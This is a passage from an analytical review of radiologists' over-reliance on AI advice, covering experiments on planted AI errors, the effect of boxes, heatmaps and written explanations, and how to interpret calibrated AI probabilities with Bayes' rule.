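Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both of the cases in which they received wrong advice, and another 28% misdiagnosed neither. Among the other physicians, 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% misdiagnosed neither. Radiologists were therefore wrong in about half of all readings with wrong advice, and the other physicians in about 62%.

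Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who were wrong both times "susceptible", but two cases are too few to identify a type of person. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each piece of wrong advice, a quarter would accept both and a quarter neither, which is close to what the study found. This may be why none of the characteristics the researchers measured predicted susceptibility.

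The experiment had no unaided condition. The researchers argued that judging someone else's diagnosis is a different task from producing one, and that comparing two sources of advice would be more direct. This design let them answer their question about the label, but it leaves the over-reliance rate unknown. The gap between right and wrong advice was especially large for two cases that tested known blind spots, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs, where many radiologists might have missed the disease without any advice.

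The scoring was also lenient, because a physician who rejected a wrong diagnosis got credit even if the alternative was wrong. Prinster and colleagues also measured accuracy under wrong advice, in an experiment mainly about explanations.

### Less experienced readers

Experience seems to protect radiologists against wrong advice, although most of the evidence comes from images other than chest radiographs. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a grade for each mammogram. The suggestions were all right for the first ten, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

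| Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right, but when they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with unaided reading. The experienced radiologists may simply have been better at grading those 12 mammograms. Because there were more than two possible grades, a reader could also be wrong without following the AI.

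Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall, in 20 brain examinations, reading each one with and without a commercial AI tool at least four weeks apart. The researchers deliberately included ten examinations in which the tool had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, so the errors were the tool's own but unusually frequent.

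Without AI, the three groups of readers judged these false findings about equally well. Residents and specialist neuroradiologists each rated the spot as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings, and board-certified radiologists did so in 18. With the false mark on screen, the number fell to 7 for residents and 14 for board-certified radiologists but stayed at 19 for neuroradiologists, so the groups differed in their response to the advice. Residents also recommended a follow-up MRI in 21 readings with the mark, up from 9 without it.

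Yet the residents also benefited most. Their sensitivity for real aneurysms rose from 69% to 100%, while sensitivity in the other two groups was already close to the maximum. With three readers per group, one unusual resident could account for much of this. The researchers also told all readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images, which may encourage reliance.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a similar pattern in breast imaging. Residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of 150 readings when the AI estimates were right and in 67.3% of 150 when they were wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell mainly among early-stage residents. The estimates came from ChatGPT-4 Turbo, an old model by now, but its age matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors deliberately.

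For chest radiographs, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) also concludes that benefit and risk are both greatest among junior doctors, though it cites the mammography experiment for the risk. In its own data, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, so experienced doctors can also gain a lot.

### Whether planted errors are too common

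Most of these experiments contain more wrong advice than a hospital would accept. The advice was wrong in 25% of the cases in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, 30% of the mammograms after training, and half of the aneurysm examinations. Bernstein and colleagues used wrong advice in 13% of cases, which is closer to a real tool, but their AI still missed a cancer in one of every 23 images, compared with about one of every 830 patients in the earlier example with a prevalence of 0.6%.

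This objection can be partly answered, because an over-reliance rate covers only cases where the advice is wrong, and a hospital can combine it with the error rate of its own tool. In the invented example, the AI adds about 6 right answers per 100 readings if 30% of its outputs are wrong, and about 14 if 10% are wrong. The average accuracy in a planted-error study therefore predicts accuracy in practice poorly, but the rates may still be useful.

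The more serious problem is that the over-reliance rate may depend on how often the AI is wrong. Readers may become suspicious if they see frequent mistakes and stop checking if they hardly ever see one. If so, experiments in which the AI makes many errors will underestimate how often a radiologist accepts a rare one.

The most direct evidence on how an AI's error rate affects reliance comes from people without medical training. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues had online participants search for a T among similar L-like shapes. A simulated AI drew a box around the supposed target, and the researchers varied its accuracy from 50% to 95%. When accuracy was very high, participants became less likely to notice the AI's errors. They also found it much harder to spot a target that the AI had missed than to reject a false box.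 These experiments isolate the effect of the error rate well, but they provide little evidence of how strong it would be among radiologists with a patient's health at stake.

Evidence from chest radiographs is consistent with this but less direct. In *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules* (2023), Lee, Hong and colleagues had 30 readers interpret 120 radiographs without AI and then again with one of two AI models. They didn't tell the readers that the models differed. One was less accurate because the researchers had trained it on only 10% of the data, according to RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023). Readers changed their answer to follow the more accurate model in 67% of 334 cases and the less accurate one in 59% of 386.

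This measure counts good and bad changes together, so it isn't an over-reliance rate. Some of the extra changes may have been sensible responses to better advice. But readers with the weaker model still followed it more often than not, and their AUC stayed at 0.75. RSNA describes a case in which a radiologist with 17 years of experience correctly marked a three-centimetre cancer, then withdrew the mark because the weaker model rated the image as normal.

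The mammography experiment in which radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare offers only indirect support, because it concerns rare disease rather than rare AI errors. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, research on automated diagnosis generally finds that people rely more on a more reliable system, but by less than its reliability warrants. A very accurate AI could therefore produce more over-reliance and more under-reliance than it should, at the same time.

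An AI can still help on average even if over-reliance increases a lot. Suppose the over-reliance rate in the invented example doubles to 60% when only 10% of outputs are wrong. The AI would then add 12 right answers per 100 readings instead of 14. The extra harm would fall on the few patients for whom the AI was wrong, some of whom might have a cancer that the radiologist would have found without the AI.

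False alarms may affect radiologists differently than misses do, because radiologists may learn to dismiss flags that are mostly false. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study of a commercial mammography tool, in which ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. With AI, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on cancers that the tool had missed, but their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on healthy breasts that it had wrongly marked.

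The rise in specificity conflicts with the increase in false positives that Bernstein and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the mammography tool displayed a score with each mark. In one normal mammogram, the marks had scores of 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the patient fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them, which the label "Abnormal" alone could not do. Practice could also have contributed, because the AI session came second.

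These errors came from a real tool, so the result counters the complaint that researchers invent unrealistic ones. But the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, so the study doesn't show what happens when errors are rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm in the wider literature comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

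### Ways to reduce over-reliance

Bernstein and colleagues' comparison of sessions suggests that radiologists are more reluctant to contradict the AI when its result is kept permanently. False positives were less common when radiologists believed that the AI result would be deleted (80.5% against 86.0%, p = 0.03). Missed cancers were also less common, but not significantly (p = 0.13). Fear of lawsuits would explain this, and two readers in the aneurysm study said that they would feel legally obliged to follow up an AI finding they doubted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists accountability as a factor in automation bias. Still, the difference in false positives is about two of 40 readings, and deleting AI results would make mistakes harder to investigate later, so this evidence is a weak basis for deleting them.

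Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04) when suspicious areas were marked with a box. This is puzzling, because images with a false "Normal" result had no box. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images saved radiologists effort, which they could spend on the unmarked ones. However, the session with boxes always came last, so practice is an equally good explanation. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, raise the opposite concern, that marks capture attention and may worsen over-reliance.

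Changing when the advice appears looks more promising. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared marks shown with a mammogram to marks shown only after participants had searched it themselves. The later marks led to fewer missed cancers overall and no more false alarms. This favours second readers over concurrent readers, although the evidence comes from a psychology experiment, not from radiologists at work. Gaube and colleagues had suggested showing AI advice only on request. Few of Kunar's participants used the marks when given the choice, so this arrangement may replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

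Training might also help, but its content probably matters. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. Gaube and colleagues propose practice cases that show a particular system's strengths and weaknesses. The mammogram and aneurysm experiments both used practice cases with only right advice, which the aneurysm researchers intended to build trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later. It would therefore be worth giving half the readers in such an experiment some practice cases with typical AI errors and comparing the two groups' over-reliance and under-reliance rates.

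## Testing whether explanations help

In two of the three AI sessions in Bernstein and colleagues' lung cancer experiment, radiologists saw only the word "Normal" or "Abnormal", so they had nothing to check. An explanation is any further information about why the AI produced its output or how it works. For example, the AI might draw a box around a suspected nodule. If the box surrounds a nipple, which can look like a nodule on a radiograph, a radiologist can reject the advice with some confidence. If it surrounds a faint spot behind the heart that she had overlooked, she can look again and accept the advice.

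### A test for explanations

An explanation should help a radiologist tell right advice from wrong. It succeeds if she accepts more of the right advice without accepting more of the wrong advice, or if she rejects more of the wrong advice and still accepts as much of the right advice. If she accepts more of both, the explanation has only made the AI more persuasive.

Overall accuracy can't distinguish these outcomes. Take a yes-or-no question, so that rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer. If *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, and readers accept a share *R* of the right advice and a share *W* of the wrong advice, then

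accuracy = (1 − w)·R + w·(1 − W).

The table uses invented figures, with a quarter of the advice wrong.

| Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Makes all advice more persuasive | 90% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Exposes some of the errors | 80% | 30% | 77.5% |
| Supports only the right advice | 90% | 50% | 80% |

Readers are equally accurate with the persuasive explanation and the one that exposes errors, but they accept twice as much wrong advice with the persuasive one. If an explanation raises both *R* and *W* by *d*, accuracy changes by (1 − 2w)·d. Accuracy therefore rises whenever the AI is right more than half the time, so even a meaningless explanation can look useful in a study if readers find it convincing. A proper test needs to include both right and wrong advice, each with and without the explanation.

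An explanation can pass this test only if it tends to look worse when the advice is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and its explanations look sound for 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, its advice is right 82% of the time when the explanation looks sound and 44% of the time when it doesn't. If 80% of explanations look sound whether the advice is right or wrong, both figures are 70%, and the explanation doesn't help the radiologist judge whether the advice is right.

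### Boxes, heatmaps, examples and text

A *local explanation*, such as a box or an arrow, accounts for one AI output, and a *global explanation* describes how the AI works in general. A detection model usually learns to draw boxes by training on images on which radiologists have marked the disease. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) also describes a method that derives boxes from the locations mentioned in radiology reports.

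Grad-CAM, a common method of making heatmaps, works backwards from a finished classifier to estimate how much each area of the image contributed to the AI's score. In the model that Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, used, the network reduces the radiograph to a grid of 7 × 7 cells and computes 1,024 features for each cell. Write A_k(i,j) for the strength of feature *k* in one cell and *y* for the AI's score for, say, pneumonia. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly *y* responds to a small increase in feature *k*, averaged over the 49 cells:

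α_k = (1/49) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i,j).

It then uses these weights to add up the features in each cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

heat(i,j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k(i,j)).

Finally, software stretches the 49 values over the image as smooth colours. If the radiograph is 35 centimetres wide, each value covers an area about 5 centimetres across. The heatmap can show that the AI relied on the lower right lung, but it can't outline a one-centimetre nodule.

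One kind of global explanation is a typical example of the disease the AI suggests, such as pneumonia. The software shows an image of that disease from the AI's training data, and the radiologist compares it with her patient's radiograph. She can see what the AI treats as a typical case, but the example doesn't show her where to look on her patient's radiograph.

Written reasoning also explains a single prediction. The model used by Kayser and colleagues predicts a finding, then writes a sentence based on that finding and the image features. It learned from real radiology reports, so its text sounds like a radiologist's. Because the model predicts the finding before writing the text, it will tend to justify even a wrong finding. Researchers can also prompt a general language model to reason step by step towards a diagnosis.

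An explanation may be true of the patient but have little to do with how the AI reached its answer. Kayser and colleagues therefore distinguish an explanation's *correctness* (whether it is factually right) from its *faithfulness* (whether it reflects the model's reasoning). A radiologist can check correctness against the image but has no practical way to check faithfulness.

### Boxes against typical examples

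In 2022, Prinster and colleagues compared local and global explanations in a study published in *Radiology* in 2024. They recruited 220 US physicians: 132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician diagnosed the same eight chest radiographs that Gaube and colleagues used in their 2021 experiment on advice from an AI or a colleague.

Each physician read a short clinical history, opened the radiograph, and chose when to see advice from a fictitious AI called ChestAId. She could accept the suggested findings and diagnosis, edit them, or replace them with her own. Of the eight cases, the researchers randomly chose six to come with correct advice and two to come with incorrect advice. Some physicians always saw boxes on the radiograph, and the others always saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. Each piece of advice also came with a randomly chosen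 confidence level between 65% and 94%.

| | Boxes | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

When the advice was correct, physicians were clearly more accurate if they saw boxes. The largest differences were for a rib fracture (64% with boxes, 46% without) and a hiatus hernia (97% and 80%), in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. Rib fractures are easy to overlook, which may explain why a box helped.

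When the advice was wrong, physicians were 2.5 points less accurate with boxes than without them, a difference that could easily be chance. But if we treat the readings as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 points worse to 6 points better, so the data don't rule out serious harm. (The article's standard errors for these two rates, about one point each, are too small. They match a calculation that divides by all 1,735 readings instead of the 191 or 238 in each group.) To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss as large as the 7.5-point gain, the study would have needed about 480 readings with wrong advice in each group. At two per physician, that means about 240 physicians per group, more than the whole study had.

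Physicians could be wrong without following the AI, as in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, so they may have followed fewer than 76% of the wrong suggestions shown with boxes.

The biggest limitation is that every physician saw some kind of explanation, so boxes may have improved accuracy, typical examples may have reduced it, or both. Three radiologists created the boxes and chose the examples to imitate a very good AI, so a real tool's boxes would probably be less precise. Most participants (166 of 220) were residents, and the results may not hold for more experienced physicians.

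The AI's stated confidence also seemed to matter, but differently for radiologists and other physicians. When the AI's advice was correct, the other physicians did significantly better with boxes than with examples only if the stated confidence was at least 80%, while radiologists did so only if it was below 80%. Prinster and colleagues suggest that boxes shown with high confidence especially swayed the non-radiologists, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of examples shown with low confidence. However, the researchers also drew tighter boxes and chose more classic examples when confidence was high, so physicians may have responded to the pictures rather than the percentage. The estimated benefit of boxes for radiologists was also positive at high confidence, though not significant, so the two groups differed less sharply than the significance results alone suggest.

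### How quickly physicians accept advice

Prinster and colleagues propose that boxes work by increasing *simple trust*, which they also call "reliance without verification". They measure it as the percentage agreement or disagreement between the final diagnosis and the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering the advice. Roughly speaking, a physician who fully accepts the advice after 10 seconds scores 100/10 = 10, and one who fully accepts it after 40 seconds scores 2.5. A physician who completely rejects it after 10 seconds scores −10.

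Simple trust was higher with boxes than with typical examples, by an estimated 1.37 when the advice was right and 1.32 when it was wrong. These similar increases suggest that boxes made the advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong, so the small drop in accuracy with wrong advice may be real.

But the measure combines agreement with speed, and a box is quicker to take in than a second radiograph. Physicians spent about 19 seconds on correct advice with a box and 23 seconds with a typical example. If they had all fully accepted the advice, this time difference alone would have produced scores of 5.3 and 4.3, without any difference in how much they trusted the AI or how carefully they checked it. A radiologist who verifies the advice by immediately recognising a pneumothorax in the box also gets a high score. Researchers would need other evidence, such as eye movements, to tell quick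 checking from no checking.

### Explanations against no explanation

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared advice with and without an explanation, but all the advice was correct. The 223 physicians, 106 of them radiologists, reviewed the same eight radiographs. For a random half of the cases, the explanation was given as arrows pointing to the relevant area. The researchers analysed only six cases because one showed a healthy chest with nothing to mark and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

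Arrows raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 points (p = 0.042) and that of the radiologists by 3.4 points (p = 0.12). The radiologists had less room to improve, because their accuracy without arrows was already 88% when the advice was attributed to a human radiologist. On the hardest case, arrows seemed to help the radiologists considerably too.

Since the advice was always correct, a physician who agreed with all of it would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore measured only whether physicians accepted correct advice, and arrows that just made the advice more persuasive could have produced the same result. Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice because they worried that an error in such a short test would lead physicians to dismiss the advisor as incompetent.

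Arrows may also have helped less when the advice was labelled as AI. In the researchers' statistical model, arrows multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.30 when the advice was labelled as human, but by only about 1.3 (2.30 × 0.57) when it was labelled as AI. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

A 2022–2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues comes closer to the full test, although none of the participants were recruited as radiologists. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short case descriptions with chest radiographs and identified the causes of the patients' acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to AI predictions with explanations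 and 231 to predictions without them.

Each clinician saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* lists three biased models, one for each disease. The explanations were marked images that should have revealed the bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

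Without AI, clinicians had an accuracy of 73.0%. The table shows how far the AI moved it.

| Predictions | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations made both figures slightly better. But the improvement with the biased model, 2.3 points before rounding, has a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so explanations may have done nothing or may have undone more than half of the harm. The researchers conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm, but a safer conclusion is that the study failed to show that they did.

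Discouragingly, clinicians were still much less accurate when the images marked bone instead of lung. Perhaps they treated the marked area as a place to look for disease, not as evidence about the AI's reliability. Radiologists might notice the problem more readily because they know better which parts of a radiograph are relevant to pneumonia.

### Written reasoning

Kayser and colleagues used many more images to test right and wrong advice with and without explanations. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest radiographs but were mostly not radiologists. Each saw the AI's suggested finding alone on 20 radiographs, with a heatmap on 20, with a written explanation on 20, and with both on 20. The suggested finding was right in 70% of cases. Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was.

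Averaged over all cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text explanations than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with text and heatmaps together. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps, because they were more willing to follow the AI anyway. Text therefore seems to have made the AI more persuasive without helping participants judge whether it was right.

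Text and heatmaps together worked better, but only when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, as in the Bayes example. The combination raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation when good explanations came with correct advice and poor ones with wrong advice. But when the AI was wrong and its text described the image fairly accurately, participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with it than when it gave no explanation. The researchers selected cases to include explanations of every quality, so matches and mismatches may be more or less common with a real tool.

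Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, give a more favourable account of written reasoning. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and had them diagnose 20 published cases with CT or MRI images, not chest radiographs. One group had no AI, and the other three each saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

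Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helps radiologists recognise the AI's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's give only limited support for this.

| GPT-4 output | Matched when diagnosis and explanation were right | Matched when both were wrong |
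|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists distinguished correct from incorrect advice much better with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but no better than with the plain diagnosis. When the suggested diagnosis was correct, they matched it in 94.0% of readings with wrong reasoning and 90.8% with right reasoning. If they had been checking the steps carefully, we would expect them to match it more often when the reasoning was right, although they may have recognised many of these diagnoses without help.

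The gain from step-by-step reasoning over the plain diagnosis may come partly from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage after adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right (p = 0.016), but no significant advantage when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Each group also had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so differences in skill could account for some of the gain.

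The list did poorly even though doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong in 35% of cases with this format, and these cases only partly overlapped with the ones it got wrong in the other two formats, so the 80% may partly reflect differences in the cases.

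Expertise may protect readers against explanations that are well written but wrong. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* describes a South Korean study in which subspecialised readers resisted wrong diagnoses that came with well-written explanations, while readers without that training accepted them. This would fit the results of Kayser and colleagues, since most of their participants were not radiologists.

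### What physicians prefer

Wagner and Schlippe surveyed 33 doctors and medical students, about four of whom worked in radiology, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Participants rated eight kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. A box with a written report scored highest for understandability, completeness, speed and practical use. Its understandability score was 4.18, compared with 3.24 for a diagnosis without explanation and 2.73 for a heatmap.

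The same participants trusted half of the false AI diagnoses they saw. Even with the box and report, 32% of their diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Each kind of explanation came with only one right and one wrong diagnosis, so the survey can't show which kind leads to the fewest errors. One example in Wagner and Schlippe's paper does show how a written report could expose an error. The AI's diagnosis is atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), but the report below it describes a small pneumothorax and doesn't mention atelectasis.

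Physicians' ratings of explanations sometimes match their performance. In the 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the internal and emergency physicians rated advice with arrows slightly higher and also did better with it. In other studies, ratings didn't reflect measured differences in accuracy. Physicians in the experiment by Prinster and colleagues didn't rate the AI as significantly more useful with boxes than with typical examples, and they weren't significantly more confident in their diagnoses. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's output found it about equally helpful in all three formats.

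On average, participants in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues ranked text explanations first, although text misled them most, and heatmaps last, below no explanation. They also estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. Yet when the AI was wrong, they did better with heatmaps. They may have disliked heatmaps partly because the coloured areas often looked wrong, but seeing the shoulder highlighted is a good reason to doubt a diagnosis of pneumonia.

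## Showing the AI's uncertainty as a probability

Prinster and colleagues attached a randomly chosen confidence level to every piece of advice in their experiment. In a real tool, the classifier usually calculates a score for each finding before it produces a label, and the software can show that score as a percentage. A percentage is a simple kind of *uncertainty display*, anything on screen that shows how sure the AI is. It could help a radiologist decide when to trust the AI if the number is accurate and she knows how to combine it with her own opinion.

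### What a score of 40% means

An AI is *calibrated* if its percentages match how often the disease is present. Among patients scored at 40%, about 40% should have the disease, and among those scored at 5%, about 5% should. This test is stricter than Martin's test of radiologists, which compared only their average confidence with their average accuracy.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee calibration, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score from a calibrated AI would leave the AUC unchanged, but patients with a displayed score of 20% would have the disease 40% of the time. Calibration doesn't guarantee usefulness either. If 20% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, an AI that gives everyone a score of 20% is calibrated, but its scores don't help a radiologist tell which patients have pneumonia.

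Calibration also depends on prevalence. Suppose an AI is calibrated in a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease. A score of 40% there raises the odds of disease from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of about 2.7. Where 0.6% of patients have the disease, the same factor raises the probability only to about 1.6%, so a displayed 40% would be far too high. A tool whose scores were well calibrated in an enriched reader study may therefore need recalibrating before a hospital shows them to radiologists.

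### Combining two opinions about one image

Suppose the radiologist has read the image and puts the probability of disease at 10%. The AI then shows 40%. She shouldn't simply choose one number or take the average. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = own odds × P(this score | disease) / P(this score | no disease).

The radiologist's own odds of disease are 1:9. At a prevalence of 20%, a calibrated AI score of 40% is about 2.7 times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. Multiplying her odds by 2.7 gives odds of about 0.30, or a probability of 23%.

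This calculation is right only if the AI's evidence is independent of hers, which is unlikely when both come from the same image. If a pale patch has already influenced her opinion and also raised the AI's score, she would count it twice. She needs the ratio among patients to whom she would give a 10% chance of disease. The table uses invented figures to show three possibilities for 1,000 such patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

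| What the AI adds | Diseased patients with a score near 40% | Healthy patients with a score near 40% | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | 16 of 100 | 54 of 900 | 23% |
| Nothing she hasn't already seen | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% |
| A score near 40% is typical of harmless scars | 10 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 5% |

In the last row, she should lower her estimate even though the AI's score is four times as high. She gave these patients 10% because she thought she recognised a scar, and the AI tends to score scars at around 40%, so a score of 40% supports her view.

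Radiologists have no such table at work. But a radiologist who knows the tool well can ask what score she would expect if the patch were a scar and what score if it were disease. This is much more useful than asking whether 40% is a high number.

The new probability affects the patient only if it changes whether the radiologist recommends follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues estimate from radiologists' follow-up choices that the typical reader in their experiment treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding. Such a reader should recommend follow-up when the probability exceeds about 33%. All three answers in the table are below that threshold, so none would lead her to recommend it.

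### The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues

Agarwal and colleagues tested how 227 radiologists combine AI probabilities with their own opinions. The radiologists assessed radiographs from 324 patients under four conditions: with the radiograph alone, with the AI probabilities, with the clinical history, or with both. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 research model. Most participants worked for teleradiology companies, which report images remotely for hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam.

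For each finding, the radiologist moved a slider to the probability that it was present. The slider had six labeled ranges, such as "Unlikely" for 30% to 50% and "Possible" for 50% to 70%. She also said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up for any finding she hadn't ruled out. Participants read in the instructions that the AI used only the radiograph and had performed at or near expert level in earlier research. In a survey at the end, only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate.

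The reference standard was the average probability given by the five-expert panel described earlier, with a threshold of 50%. All five were chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York with at least ten years of experience.

The researchers used three designs because each has a different weakness.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 15 patients in each condition, none of them twice | No reader sees the same patient with and without AI |
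| 2 | 33 | 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart | Readers may remember patients |
| 3 | 35 | 50 patients without AI, then the same 50 with it | The AI's effect includes a second look and practice |

Design 2 made it possible to check whether radiologists remembered the AI's scores from the first session. If they did, their answers in the second session should have stayed closer to those scores even with the AI switched off, but this did not happen. This is good evidence that two weeks was long enough to forget the AI's scores, though radiologists might still have remembered their own answers.

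### What the AI and the clinical history changed

The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a pale area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart or central chest. For these, the AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. It compared less well with them on some narrower findings, such as pneumothorax, for which it outperformed only 43%. Statistically combining the AI's score with the radiologist's own opinion gave an AUC of 0.88, so radiologists could have gained from the AI if they had used it well.

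Seeing the AI's probability moved radiologists' own probabilities closer to the AI's, but not closer to the panel's answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average distance between the radiologists' probability and the AI's was 21.2 points without AI and 4.0 points less with it. The average distance from the panel's answer, which counted as 0 or 100, was 22.6 points without AI and about 0.3 points more with it (95% confidence interval from 0.5 less to 1.1 more). The clinical history reduced the distance from the panel's answer by 0.9 points. The effect of the AI was about the same with and without the history.

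In the average, gains at some scores cancel out losses at others. Radiologists who saw the AI's score were more accurate when it was below 20%, but they were less accurate and made more wrong follow-up decisions when it was in the middle of the scale. Too few patients had scores above 80% to conclude much about the effect of showing a high probability of disease. Because the researchers assigned the AI at random, the lower accuracy at middle scores is good evidence that showing those scores did harm.

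Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who were uncertain and hurt those who were confident that a finding was absent. This evidence is weaker because the researchers grouped readings by the same unaided probability they used as the baseline for the AI's effect, which makes the result vulnerable to regression to the mean.

The distance measure can also give more realistic probabilities a worse score. If 20% of a group of patients have a finding, a radiologist who says 10% for all of them is 26 percentage points from the correct answer on average, while one who correctly says 20% is 32 points away. An AI that made a radiologist's probabilities more realistic could therefore appear to worsen her performance. This can't explain the additional wrong follow-up decisions, but it could affect the average distance.

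The average effect also depends on the reference standard. A negative number in the table means that radiologists moved closer to the right answer. Each effect has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 points.

| Reference standard | Effect of AI alone (points) | Effect of history alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's average, threshold 50% | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Panel's average, threshold 30% | −0.1 | −1.1 |
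| Panel's average, used as a probability | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Only cases on which the panel was clear | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Other participants who had the history | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other participants who lacked the history | +1.9 | +0.3 |

The last two standards favour unaided readers because they consist of other radiologists' unaided readings. The last one also helps with the earlier doubt that the clinical history may improve scores only because the panel had read it too. The history gave no benefit when the reference readers hadn't seen it. But those readers couldn't recognise when the history led to a better diagnosis, so this standard is biased against the history. The true benefit probably lies somewhere in between.

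Martin measured accuracy differently, by counting yes-or-no answers on 15 findings, and found that it rose from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it. If the AI caused the whole gain, it prevented about one error in 20, but part of the gain may come from the second look in design 3. The AI's average effect in this experiment was therefore small, and whether it helped or hurt depends on how researchers score the answers.

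### A model of how radiologists update

To explain why good information didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model to the 68 radiologists in designs 2 and 3, who read the same patients with and without AI. The model is

log-odds with AI = *b* × (AI log-likelihood ratio) + *d* × (own log-odds).

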